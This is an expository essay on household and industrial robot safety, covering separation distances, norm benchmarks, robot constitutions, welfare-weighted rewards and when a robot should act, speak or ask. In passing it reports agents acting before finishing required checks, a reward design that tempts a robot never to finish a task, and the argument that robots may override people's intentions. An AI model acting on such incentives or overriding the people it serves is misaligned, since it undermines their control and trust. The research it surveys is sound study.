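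A reaction time of 0.1 seconds is realistic for a simple controller. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.08 seconds for a small robot arm, with safety margins totalling 12 centimetres. But at the speeds in the table, even an extra 60 milliseconds of reaction time would add about 13 centimetres.

The formula first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now includes it among the separation formulas in Annex L. The part of that standard for robot manufacturers does not cover household consumer products or service robots that deal with the public, although a robot takes just as long to stop in a home as in a factory.

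### Slowing down and making contact

A robot doesn't have to wait until the last permissible moment and then brake hard. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two zones. Outside the larger one, the robot moves at full speed. Inside the smaller one, it makes a protective stop, which is a halt triggered by a safety function when a person comes too close. In between, its speed depends on the distance d:

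speed = full speed × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d₀ is the edge of the inner zone and d₁ is the edge of the outer one. If the inner zone ends at 0.8 metres and the outer one at 2.8, a robot 1.8 metres from someone moves at half speed.

With this rule alone, the robot could hold out the stick and stand still while the woman walked up to it, but it couldn't move the handle towards her hand. ISO 10218 also allows power and force limiting, in which a moving robot may touch someone if the contact is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how to convert a limit on contact energy into a limit on speed. The speed limit depends on which body part the robot might hit and on the effective masses of that part and the robot. A household robot would probably need both methods, keeping its distance while it crosses the room and moving slowly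 and with little force for the last half metre.

### Dividing the work by how soon the danger comes

A VLM is too slow to prevent collisions, so a simple safety function with its own sensors should do that. The VLM can then deal with dangers it can predict several seconds ahead.

The safety function can still make predictions. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a controller that calculates how close the person will come while the robot is braking, and uses the result to limit the robot's movement. It assumes that the person's acceleration towards the robot stays constant during that time. It doesn't use information about where she wants to go or what she has noticed, which affects her position less than her momentum does over a few tenths of a second.

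The safety function should also take priority over the VLM. The VLM might make the robot keep farther away from someone who is unsteady, but it should not be able to cancel a protective stop based on a prediction that she will step aside. If that prediction is wrong, nothing else will prevent the collision in time.

But a function like this can only prevent harm from the robot's own movement. It can't help the woman if she loses her balance in the middle of the room while the robot is stopped two metres away. Preventing that fall takes the slower reasoning about her stick and what she believes, and the robot has to do most of that reasoning in advance. While she is asleep, the VLM could prepare a rule such as "if she sits up, switch on the lamp and tell her where the stick is". A fast program can then carry out the rule without waiting for another answer from the VLM. The robot would still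 need to check that the rule fits the situation, since she may only be sitting up to drink some water.

Stopping isn't always safe. If a person is holding the robot's arm for support, a sudden stop could pull them off balance. The vision-language model can signal beforehand that the person is leaning on the robot, so that the safety function brakes more gradually, but the model can't detect this in time once braking has started.

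### A humanoid that kneels when people come near

In September 2026 the US company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but Agility designed this one to work near people without barriers. When it detects someone nearby, it can move out of the way, stop or avoid harm by what the company calls "assuming a seated position". Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that, in a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

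Digit 5 doesn't need a theory of mind to respond when someone gets too close. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that triggers the response. The same rule applies whether or not the person has seen the robot and wherever she is going. In this respect, Digit 5 is more like a lift door that reopens when someone breaks the light beam than like Leonardo.

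Kneeling makes sense for a machine that weighs 129 kg and has to keep its balance. A robot on wheels can usually cut its power and stay upright, but a two-legged one may fall on somebody. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier Digit that had its safety controller outside the robot and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a controller on board and added a controlled stop before the power goes off.

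Legs also make the separation distance harder to calculate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. Engineers can use the slowest measured stops as a bound, but the paper does not present the resulting distance as certified.

So far, the evidence for Digit 5's safety comes mainly from Agility. The company plans early access for customers in the first half of 2027, and it accepts that robots in shops and homes will need far more advanced technology and more evidence. In a home, kneeling could also create a danger, because a low, heavy object in a dark hall is easy to trip over. Before kneeling in the woman's way, the robot may need to consider whether she has seen it.

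### Cameras outside the robot

A robot's own sensors can't see round corners. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers a safety system, Halos, that can add cameras around the workplace. Business Report, citing Bloomberg, describes the aim as redundancy, so that if one system misreads a situation, another can intervene. Factories have used external sensing before. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* describes separation monitoring as a job for observer systems in the workcell around the robot.

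In NVIDIA's design, AI software tracks people and vehicles across the cameras and reports events such as someone entering a loading area. Another component combines reports from different cameras and discards any that arrive too late. A simple program that doesn't use AI, running on separate, isolated hardware, then makes the final safety decision and signals the robot to stop, slow down or carry on.

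Cameras like these could also help a household robot keep track of what people believe. If the robot was charging in another room when the visitor moved the stick, a camera in the hall could fill the gap in its record.

But the external system can also switch off the robot's onboard safety functions. NVIDIA's example is a self-driving forklift that keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off these safety functions so the forklift can work at full speed, and reactivates them when someone enters.

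Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss one person in 100, and their errors are independent. If either can stop the forklift, both miss only one person in 10,000. If the cameras can mute the onboard sensors, the one person in 100 whom the cameras miss can be left unprotected. NVIDIA says the arrangement is faster and more reliable than onboard sensing alone, and the certification body TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept. In a home, where a few seconds of delay matters much less than in a warehouse, there is little reason to allow muting.

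Agility is adding an external safety layer from FORT Robotics to Digit 5, including a pendant that lets a manager stop the robot at once (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). No manager would be in the bedroom at three in the morning, and external cameras may not help much there either. NVIDIA's system checks whether the cameras still have a usable view, and it treats dimmed lights as a reason to stop relying on them and return to the robot's own sensors. Unless the cameras can see in the dark, the robot would lose this extra protection when the woman gets up.

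## Judging whether an action is socially acceptable

A robot can move safely around people and still act in a socially unacceptable way. It can intrude on someone in the shower by bringing a clean towel, or embarrass a man by reminding him about his incontinence pads in front of his dinner guests. It can interrupt a phone call about a death in the family to announce that the washing has finished. It can also favour one person over another by always going to that person first when both need help.

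In these cases the robot breaks a physical social norm, a shared expectation about how to behave around others in the same space. None of these violations would trigger a protective stop. Such norms are harder to follow when the robot acts without being asked. Someone who calls from the shower for a towel has also told the robot that it may come in, but a robot that brings one unasked has to work out whether it may enter.

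### EgoNormia and norms that conflict

A hiker sees his partner get stuck in the mud. The hiker ought to help, but he may get stuck too if he wades in, so he should get to dry ground first. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) uses scenes like this to test whether vision-language models can choose well when norms conflict.

The benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos. Its norms fall into seven categories: safety, privacy, proxemics (how close to stand), politeness, cooperation, coordination and proactivity, and communication and legibility. Each question has five options, one of which is always "none". The model has to pick the most appropriate option, pick the best justification for it, and mark every sensible option.

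GPT-4o wrote each wrong option by altering the situation and giving an action that would be right in the altered version. In the example the researchers gave it, a man is walking his pet dog beside a road, and the right action is to guide it on a leash. A wrong option is to let the dog lead him, which would be right if he were blind and the dog were a guide dog. The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

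The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time. People scored 92.4%, and always choosing the same option would score 25.3%. The reasoning model o3-mini received only a written description of each scene but scored 41.5%, slightly more than GPT-4o did with the video (39.8%), which suggests that general reasoning helps with norms.

Newer models also have trouble following norms when they have to act instead of answering questions. In *NormGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of its tasks, but its "joint success" was 51% to 55%, compared with 88% for people. Joint success evidently requires both completing the task and following the norm, since a planner that ignored norms completed every task but scored zero.

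A language model listed as "Known-Norm", presumably because the researchers told it the rules, reached about 90% joint success. This suggests working out the norm is harder than following it. Humans scored lowest on allocation (67%), which seems to be the category closest to favouring one person over another. Claude Opus 5 scored 24% to 30% on allocation.

### Seeing the scene and judging it

Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions to find out why they made errors. More than 70% of the errors came from reasoning about norms, and fewer than 25% from perception. Most often, the models misjudged which actions were sensible. In other cases they prioritized the wrong norm.

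The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. In one published example, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook the scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift, which could count as a failure to see what was happening. But other evidence also suggests that models can know a norm and still choose badly. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o was right 92.5% of the time when judging images involving five norms, and 98.75% of the time when judging text. In those tests it mostly had to judge whether someone was following a given norm, whereas in EgoNormia models must decide which of several norms should take priority.

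If that is right, a better camera won't help much, but relevant examples might. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five most relevant cases from the rest of EgoNormia, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Random cases raised it only to 41.3%. On footage from a robot assistant, relevant cases raised GPT-4o's score from one correct answer out of 11 to five, though 11 questions are too few to prove much. People answered eight correctly.

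Another approach is to have a separate model identify the norm before the planner chooses an action. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether embodied agents follow unspoken norms without prompting. It includes a helper model that describes the scene and states the norm for a Gemini 3 Pro planner. One of the researchers judged the helper's hints correct in 67.3% of 550 scenarios. The other hints missed the norm or included bad advice.

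On EgoNormia, models did relatively well on safety and coordination but worse on politeness and communication, with a gap of about 10 points between the best and worst categories. This is discouraging for a robot that acts unasked. Part of the weakness on politeness may come from the test, because politeness often depends on tone of voice and the models received the videos without sound.

### What a single right answer hides

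Rezaei and colleagues accepted an action as the best one only if two annotators agreed on it, which halved the number of usable questions. The human score of 92.4%, like the scores on ASIMOV-2.0, therefore applies to situations where people already tend to agree.

All 90 annotators were based in the United States. If a norm varies between countries, a model could be marked wrong for an answer that is right in Osaka. *NormViz* (2026) addresses this by naming a country with each image and having the model judge whether the behaviour is expected, inappropriate or neutral there. The images come in pairs that differ only in the relevant behaviour, and a model has to judge both correctly. Annotators from 16 countries checked the images.

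Knowing a country's norms still gives a robot only a rough idea of what a particular household will find acceptable. The visitor asleep in the next room might be the woman's daughter, who has come to look after her mother and would be upset if the robot didn't wake her, or an acquaintance with an early flight. Turning on the lights and speaking would be welcome in the first case and rude in the second, but the two cases would look the same to the robot.

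Asking only for the best action also hides how many people object to each action. Suppose that 55% of people would prefer the robot to call out and 45% would prefer it to fetch the stick quietly, but that 40% find calling out unacceptable and only 3% object to fetching. A majority vote would favor calling out, but a robot that doesn't know its household's views should fetch the stick, because far fewer people object to that. To support that choice, a benchmark would have to publish the share of people who accept each action.

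EgoNormia's third task, marking every sensible action, comes closer to this. It is scored out of 100 by how well the selected actions overlap with the reference answers. People scored 85.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.7, and GPT-4o scored 66.0 when given a written description of the scene. Always giving the same answer would score 40.5.

### Robot constitutions

Instead of leaving the judgement to a VLM, developers can write the norms down. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a document a constitution. It is a list of rules in ordinary language that goes at the start of the model's prompt. Their team at Google DeepMind generated the rules automatically:

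1. A VLM looks at an ordinary picture from a robot's camera or a person's head-mounted camera, and proposes a change that could lead to trouble, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The VLM invents several contexts for the new picture and writes good and bad instructions for each. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot, but not for a butler clearing the table.
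4. It also writes rules that would prevent the bad behaviour, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
5. A language model merges the rules, adding a new one only if the list doesn't cover it already and it causes no ethical conflict.
6. The language model looks for a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats this for each amended version.

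Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop it from performing life-saving surgery. An amendment about minimising harm would allow the surgery.

The same team built the ASIMOV benchmark, the predecessor of ASIMOV-2.0, using the edited pictures and hospital injury reports. Rules can come from either source, but the robot constitutions in these tests used only rules from pictures. Even so, a short constitution raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with the labels on the injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%.

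To test a constitution, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a situation and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. They compared its answers with people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second, "adversary" mode, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to still obey any constitution it had. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the human labels.

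| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The headline figure of 84.3% averages the two modes. In normal use, the constitution with the best overall score improved on having none by only about four points. Most of its advantage comes from the adversary mode, where a model without a constitution has no rules to apply. That model was also at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable.

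The best constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, which slows the model down and makes the text hard to check. Another, with 32 rules drawn from science fiction, averaged 82.3% and is only about 12,500 characters long. The shorter one seems a much better choice for a robot with eight seconds to act.

Some of the rules had unintended effects. In a live demonstration, the model judged it unacceptable to cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and to cut an egg because another rule protected living things, though Sermanet and colleagues point out that some people would agree about the egg. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. That could suit a hospital, but at home it might leave the robot unable to move between rooms.

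Rules can also conflict. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, and also to identify and address potential problems proactively. In the bedroom, the robot can't ask for consent without speaking, which is itself an action that requires consent. The same constitution recommends giving safety reminders "when appropriate", so the model still has to judge when a reminder is appropriate.

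### Counting the effects on bystanders

Even a flawless constitution might allow both calling out and fetching the stick, and then the robot would need some way to compare them. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed rewarding a robot partly for how well off it leaves everyone else. In simplified form, its total reward is:

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × [P(V₁) × V₁ + P(V₂) × V₂ + …]

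The robot's own reward is what it gets for its task. Each V is an estimate of how well things will go for others from the state the robot leaves the world in, and each P is the probability that the estimate is right. The robot needs several estimates because it isn't certain what people want. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the robot ignores everyone else. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version with a separate weight for each person.

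*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the separate weights with a garden. A robot, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and each loses a point per step. Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. With a weight of 0 for Alice, the robot cuts through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks round. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because Alice's loss of 20 points now counts as 200. The fence forces Bob to walk round too, so both he and the robot lose points to protect Alice's flowers.

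In the bedroom, the robot has no task of its own, so only the woman and the visitor count. Suppose that calling out and switching on the lights is worth 10 points to her and −6 to the visitor, and that fetching the stick quietly is worth 8 to her and −1 to the visitor. All these numbers are invented, and they already allow for the chance that she startles. If her welfare has a weight of 1 and the visitor's has a weight of w, the totals are:

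Calling out: 10 − 6w

Fetching quietly: 8 − w

Fetching scores 8 − w and calling out scores 10 − 6w, where w is the visitor's weight, so fetching scores higher when w is above 0.4. If the two people count equally (w = 1), fetching scores 7 and calling out scores 4. If w is 0.2, fetching scores 7.8 and calling out scores 8.8.

The threshold is the extra benefit to her from calling out (2 points) divided by the extra cost to the visitor (5 points), or 0.4. In an emergency that made both of her benefits ten times larger, the threshold would rise to 4, and the robot would call out unless the visitor counted more than four times as much as she did, which seems right. But a modest mistake in estimating her benefit can also change the result. If calling out is really worth 13 points to her instead of 10, the two actions tie when she and the visitor count equally, and the robot has no precise way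 to tell 10 from 13.

The robot's choice also depends on the formula. Alamdari and colleagues describe a version that penalises the robot for making people worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for making them better off. Calling out and fetching both disturb the visitor a little, so a robot with this objective would do nothing and let the woman reach for a stick that isn't there. Another version considers only the person who ends up worst off. If the risk of a fall puts the woman 20 points below the visitor at the start, calling out leaves her at −10 and fetching leaves her at −12. She is the worst off either way, so the visitor's sleep doesn't affect the result and the robot would call out.

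Alamdari and colleagues tested their objectives only in small grid worlds, where they could specify what everyone wanted. They also noticed that a robot that is going to leave someone badly off may do better by never finishing, because it receives the part of the reward that concerns other people when it finishes. They proved that this doesn't happen if every step reduces the robot's total reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the robot can finish.

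### How rules, learned judgement and welfare sums fail

Rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, but a faulty rule is easy to find and delete because anyone can read it. Learned judgement handles unusual situations better because nobody has to list them in advance, but its mistakes are harder to notice. A vision-language model (VLM) that prioritizes the wrong norm can produce a justification that sounds as sensible as a correct one. It may also have learned the preferences of annotators who live very differently from the people in the house.

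A welfare sum makes trade-offs explicit, but it allows any harm to be outweighed by a large enough benefit. Suppose the robot could wake the visitor and explain that the woman needs help getting to the toilet. If the help is worth 12 points to her and the embarrassment takes away 3, telling the visitor gives the higher total. But she may feel that the robot has no right to discuss it with anybody, whatever the total.

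Alamdari and colleagues would give welfare priority here. They argued in 2024 that a well-aligned agent doesn't have to conform to social norms, which they regard as useful tools for improving everyone's welfare or by-products of doing so. The sum could in principle include her loss of privacy and give it enough weight, but the robot would have to estimate that loss at three in the morning, and a designer would be tempted to leave out whatever is hard to measure. A rule against disclosing health information without permission, except in emergencies, is cruder but much less likely to go wrong.

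So it makes sense to use rules for the few things a robot should almost never do, and a sum to choose among the remaining actions. The VLM can estimate who might be affected and how much they would mind. Its estimates could still be wrong, but a person could inspect them and see which one led to the decision.

### Who sets the weights

If nobody else chooses a weight for the visitor, the developer does, because even leaving bystanders out of the formula gives them a weight of zero.

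Sermanet and colleagues suggest that people could vote on what they want from robots, provided the voters represent those who will live or work with them. Rules that nearly everyone accepts would form a shared core, and each organisation would add its own. For example, a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever people are nearby, but that rule would make a hospital robot useless. Alamdari and colleagues also mention voting as a way to combine a group's preferences, and propose that people who are doing worse could count for more.

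Voting works less well in a home. The woman can choose the settings on her own robot, but the visitor arrived yesterday and has never seen them. If she sets the visitor's weight at 0.2, the robot will switch on the lights. A fair compromise would be for the manufacturer or a regulator to set a minimum weight for guests that the household could raise but not lower. Separate weights for named people need particular care because they would make it easy to build in discrimination.

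If the robot knows the woman better, it may not need to decide how much weight to give the visitor. The 10 points for calling out include her safety, but she may also care about the visitor's sleep. If the thought of waking the visitor subtracts 3 points, calling out is worth only 7 to her, and fetching the stick quietly is better even if the robot gives the visitor no weight. The robot could ask her the evening before how much she would mind waking the visitor.

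## Deciding whether to act, speak, ask or wait

An action that everyone in the household would accept can still be a bad idea on a particular night. If the woman reaches the bathroom safely on 99 nights out of 100, a robot that speaks or fetches her walking stick every time will nearly always disturb her needlessly, but one that never does either will do nothing on the night she falls.

### Two reasons to act unasked

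A robot can act unasked because it has inferred what someone is trying to do and can help, or because it predicts that something bad will happen and can prevent it. Buyukgoz and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022.

The woman intends to go to the bathroom, so a robot that helps people do what they intend might open the door and light the hall. It wouldn't consider falls, because she doesn't intend to fall. A robot that looks for bad outcomes would predict her walk, find that she may fall, and search for an action that makes a fall less likely. It would still need to model her beliefs, because the danger comes from her reaching for a stick that she wrongly thinks is there.

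Robots that infer people's goals date back to at least 2016. *ProAct* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists Huang and Mutlu's work from that year among such systems. Zapata and colleagues' caregiving robot acts to prevent a bad outcome by driving up to a hidden obstacle so that a person walking will notice the obstacle.

The two approaches differ in how easily the robot can learn from its mistakes. If it opens a door for a man who didn't want to go through it, he walks on, and the robot can record the error. If it brings the woman her stick and she doesn't fall, it can't tell whether the stick prevented a fall. A robot that prevents harm therefore depends much more on risks that somebody measured beforehand.

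### AToM-Bot and needs that nobody mentions

Someone working at a computer reaches for her teacup, finds it empty, puts it down and carries on. She wants more tea, but not enough to stop and ask for it. Ding, Li and colleagues built a one-armed robot on wheels to meet needs like this (*AToM-Bot*, 2024).

The robot takes a picture and prompts GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, to analyze it in stages. The model first describes the person's face, gaze, head direction, gestures and posture, along with the lighting and nearby objects. It uses these details to infer the person's physical and mental state, then their needs. Finally, it proposes something the robot can do with one gripper and breaks that into movements. For example, the robot could turn on a lamp for someone reading in the dark, but it couldn't operate a massage gun.

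Ding and colleagues staged 16 scenes in kitchens, offices, living rooms and home gyms, such as someone falling asleep on a sofa. They asked 59 people what the person in each scene needed and what would help, then had them rate the robot's answers from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 6.42 for the need, 6.15 for the solution and 6.17 for how the robot carried it out. The paper also reports the rating for the need as 91.7%, but this is 6.42 divided by 7, not the share of needs the robot identified correctly. Calculated this way, even the lowest possible rating would be 14%.

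People sometimes liked help they hadn't thought of. In one scene, only 17% of their suggestions matched the robot's solution, but they rated it 6.52. In another, 98% matched, but they rated the solution only 5.39 and disagreed widely. So a robot can't assume that people will welcome an action just because most of them would have suggested it.

AToM-Bot completed the task in 111 of 160 attempts (69.4%). A bigger limitation is that the scenes showed people in discomfort, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the robot would leave a contented person alone. The raters also judged someone else's situation and were not themselves interrupted while working. The method has stages for finding a need and meeting it, but none for deciding whether the need justifies an interruption.

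### When the robot's aim differs from the person's

When someone lifts a full bag out of a bin, a robot that has inferred her intention will expect her to tie the bag next. If the robot tries to tie the bag itself, it will get in her way. Zhu and colleagues would have the robot prepare a new bag instead.

Their benchmark describes each of 75 tasks as a graph in which arrows show which steps must come before others. Some steps require all the earlier steps that lead to them, and others require only one. The robot can always wait, but it discards every step that isn't possible yet and prefers one that can go on in parallel with the person's work. It also tries to avoid switching between parallel strands of the task. It measures this switching by entropy, which is zero if all of someone's steps belong to one strand and one bit if they are split evenly between two.

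The benchmark has 5,383 videos with 91,581 labelled steps. The system that Zhu and colleagues trained outperformed strong proprietary models by 6.21% at detecting when to step in, on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. It also saved 0.25 more steps and chose parallel actions 15.58% more often. The last result is the least surprising, because the system's search is designed to favour parallel actions.

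Zhu and colleagues also argue, citing earlier studies, that a robot's intentions need not match the person's, since people's intentions may be poor in some situations. In a modest version of this claim, the robot takes a different step towards a goal the person shares, as with the new bag. Fetching the stick while the woman walks to the door is similar, because she presumably wants to get there without falling. In a much bolder version, the robot pursues a goal she doesn't share, such as keeping her in bed, which raises the problem of paternalism.

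ProAct's results support only the modest version of the claim. Its safety videos, taken from a collection of crime footage, don't test which action the robot should choose, so they can't show whether a robot does better by overriding someone's plan.

### When the benefit exceeds the cost

Suppose that p is the chance of harm if the robot does nothing, L is how bad the harm would be, e is the share of it that an action would avert, and c is what the action costs the people in the house. Then the action is better than doing nothing when:

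p × e × L > c

The cost includes interrupted sleep, embarrassment and lost privacy, along with whatever weight the visitor's comfort has. When several actions pass this test, the robot should choose the one with the lowest expected total:

total = p × (1 − e) × L + c

In the bedroom example, suppose a fall counts as 100 points of harm, and p is the probability that the woman falls if the robot waits. Telling her where her stick is averts 40% of the expected harm but adds 0.5 points of its own. Bringing it to her averts 60% but adds 3 points. The totals are then 100p for waiting, 60p + 0.5 for speaking, and 40p + 3 for bringing the stick. These numbers are invented and separate from those used earlier for the robot's three plans.

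| Chance of a fall | Wait | Speak | Bring the stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **1.0** | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 5.0 | **3.5** | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.0 | **6.5** | 7.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 12.5 | **11.0** |

The robot should wait when the risk of a fall is below 1.25%, speak between 1.25% and 12.5%, and bring the stick above 12.5%. Speaking becomes better than waiting at 0.5 / 40, or 1.25%. Bringing the stick becomes better than waiting at 3 / 60, or 5%, but speaking is still better than both at that risk. Compared with speaking, bringing the stick averts another 20 points per fall but has a penalty 2.5 points larger, so it becomes the best choice only above 2.5 / 20, or 12.5%.

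The share of falls averted, e, has to account for falls that the robot causes. In the earlier example, the robot raised the chance of a fall from 4% to 6.7% by rushing in with the stick. That makes e negative, so the robot shouldn't rush in, even if doing so has no other drawback.

Small changes in the penalty assigned to an action can also remove an option. If speaking would wake the visitor and its penalty rose from 0.5 to 2, speaking would never be the best choice. The robot should then wait if the risk is below 5% and bring the stick if it is higher. This sensitivity is worrying because nobody can measure how bad a disturbed night is to within a point or two. A developer can at least check which decisions stay the same over a reasonable range of penalties, and have the robot prefer the milder action when the decision changes within that range.

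### What an alarm means when falls are rare

The rule uses p, the chance of a fall, but an alarm alone isn't enough to determine p. Suppose that 1% of the woman's night walks end in a fall. The robot's alarm goes off in 90% of the walks that would end in a fall (its sensitivity) and in 5% of the safe ones.

Of 10,000 walks, 100 would end in a fall, and the alarm would go off for 90 of them. It would also go off for 495 of the 9,900 safe walks. Only 90 of the 585 alarms would be real:

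Pr(fall | alarm) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

This risk is above 12.5%, so the robot should bring the stick. If the alarm went off in 10% of safe walks instead, there would be 990 false alarms, and the risk after an alarm would be 90 / 1,080, or about 8%. Speaking would then be the better choice. The better choice changes at a false alarm rate of about 6.4%, so a small difference between two detectors can determine whether the robot should drive up to her in the dark.

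How often people fall on such walks (the base rate) matters just as much. If only one walk in 1,000 ended in a fall, the risk after an alarm from the better detector would be under 2%, and speaking would be barely worthwhile. With the worse detector, the risk would be 0.9%, and the robot should wait.

A trial in which danger is common can easily mislead developers about how often a robot's alarms will be correct where danger is rare. In Zapata and colleagues' simulated trials, 61% of the alarms were correct, but by their figures the walker was in danger in nearly a third of the runs counted. The robot raised a false alarm in about 30% of the safe runs. If only 1% of walks were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. With the invented values above, that would justify a spoken warning but not driving over to somebody. Their robot couldn't have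 given a spoken warning because it had no loudspeaker.

The base rate also has to fit the situation. If the stick is missing, the robot should use a higher rate than on an ordinary night, unless the alarm is already based partly on that. Otherwise the robot counts the same evidence twice and overestimates the risk.

### Whether to take another look

When the robot isn't sure, it could wait for more evidence. The detector with 10% false alarms puts the risk at 8.3%. If the robot speaks at once, the expected total is 5.5 points.

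Now suppose it checks again, with a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. One time in six, that test also raises an alarm and the risk rises to 45%. Otherwise the risk falls to 1%, and the robot can leave her alone. If there is still time to bring the stick, the expected total is:

1/6 × 21 + 5/6 × 1 ≈ 4.3

So the second look saves 1.2 points. But the robot has time for only one answer from the VLM before it must set off for the stick, so after a second look it can only speak. The expected total is then 5.4, hardly better than speaking immediately, because almost all the value of waiting comes from the actions that are still possible afterwards.

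The robot could avoid this by moving quietly towards the stick while it waits for the answer. The second test would also need to use different evidence, such as sound, because two pictures from the same camera in the same dark room are likely to produce the same mistake.

Outside robotics, AI agents seem inclined to act too early. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Lin et al., 2026) describes SafeActBench, a benchmark that measures whether the evidence available at the time justified an action, separately from whether the action turned out to be correct. In every configuration tested, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, agents attempted a large share of their actions before completing the required investigation.

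Robot developers should also judge a decision separately from its result. If the robot brings the stick when the risk of a fall is 2%, and the woman would have fallen without it, the robot made a poor decision by the rule above and was lucky. A developer who rewarded it for the result would teach it to bring the stick whenever the risk is 2%, even though she would not fall on about 49 of every 50 such nights.

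### When asking is worth the delay

The robot may see that the woman is unsteady if it looks again, but only she knows whether she would mind a robot bringing her stick. Researchers study this situation with assistance games, in which a robot and a person share the person's goal, but the robot has to find out what that goal is.

Suppose that bringing the stick is worth 4 points if she would welcome it and −6 if she would find it humiliating, and that the robot thinks there is a 70% chance she would welcome it. Bringing it without asking is worth:

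0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1

Bringing the stick without asking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point and doing nothing is worth 0, so a robot that couldn't ask should bring it. If it asks first and she answers correctly, it brings the stick only when she wants it, which is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. Asking is the best choice as long as the question itself lowers this value by less than 1.8 points, which is the expected harm of bringing the stick when she doesn't want it (0.3 × 6).

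This is why uncertainty about someone's preferences favours deferring to them. If the robot were 99% sure that she would welcome the stick, asking would gain only 0.06 points, too little to justify even a short question. If it were completely sure, it would calculate that asking had no value, even if it was wrong about what she wanted. Designers who want a robot to defer therefore have to keep it from becoming certain too easily.

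The answer also has to be informative. If she is half asleep and gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the value of asking falls from 1.8 points to about 0.9. If she is wrong more than 39% of the time, the robot does better following its own estimate.

Her false belief causes a different problem. If the robot asks "Do you need help?", she may honestly say no because she thinks the stick is by the door, even if she knows exactly what she wants. Her answer wouldn't help the robot decide what to do. If it instead says "Your stick is in the hall. Shall I bring it?", it corrects her belief and leaves the choice to her.

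That takes perhaps two seconds to say and another two for her to answer, which leaves the robot too little time to fetch the stick before she reaches the door. It could ask her to wait, which may be the best solution if she is still sitting on the bed. For something that happens often, it makes more sense to ask during the day. At lunchtime the robot can easily ask, "If your stick has moved in the night, should I bring it or just tell you?" and use her answer for many nights.

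### Asking when several actions seem right

Because a VLM's stated confidence is unreliable, the robot can't simply ask for help whenever that number is low. Ren, Dixit and colleagues addressed this with KnowNo, a system they presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). In KnowNo, a language model lists possible next steps and gives each one a probability. A statistical method called conformal prediction then determines which of them the robot should still take seriously. The method works like this:

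1. Developers collect n example situations in which somebody has marked the right action.
2. For each example, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action.
3. They choose how often the robot may leave out the right action, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score at position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, becomes the cutoff q.
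4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If only one action remains, the robot takes it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

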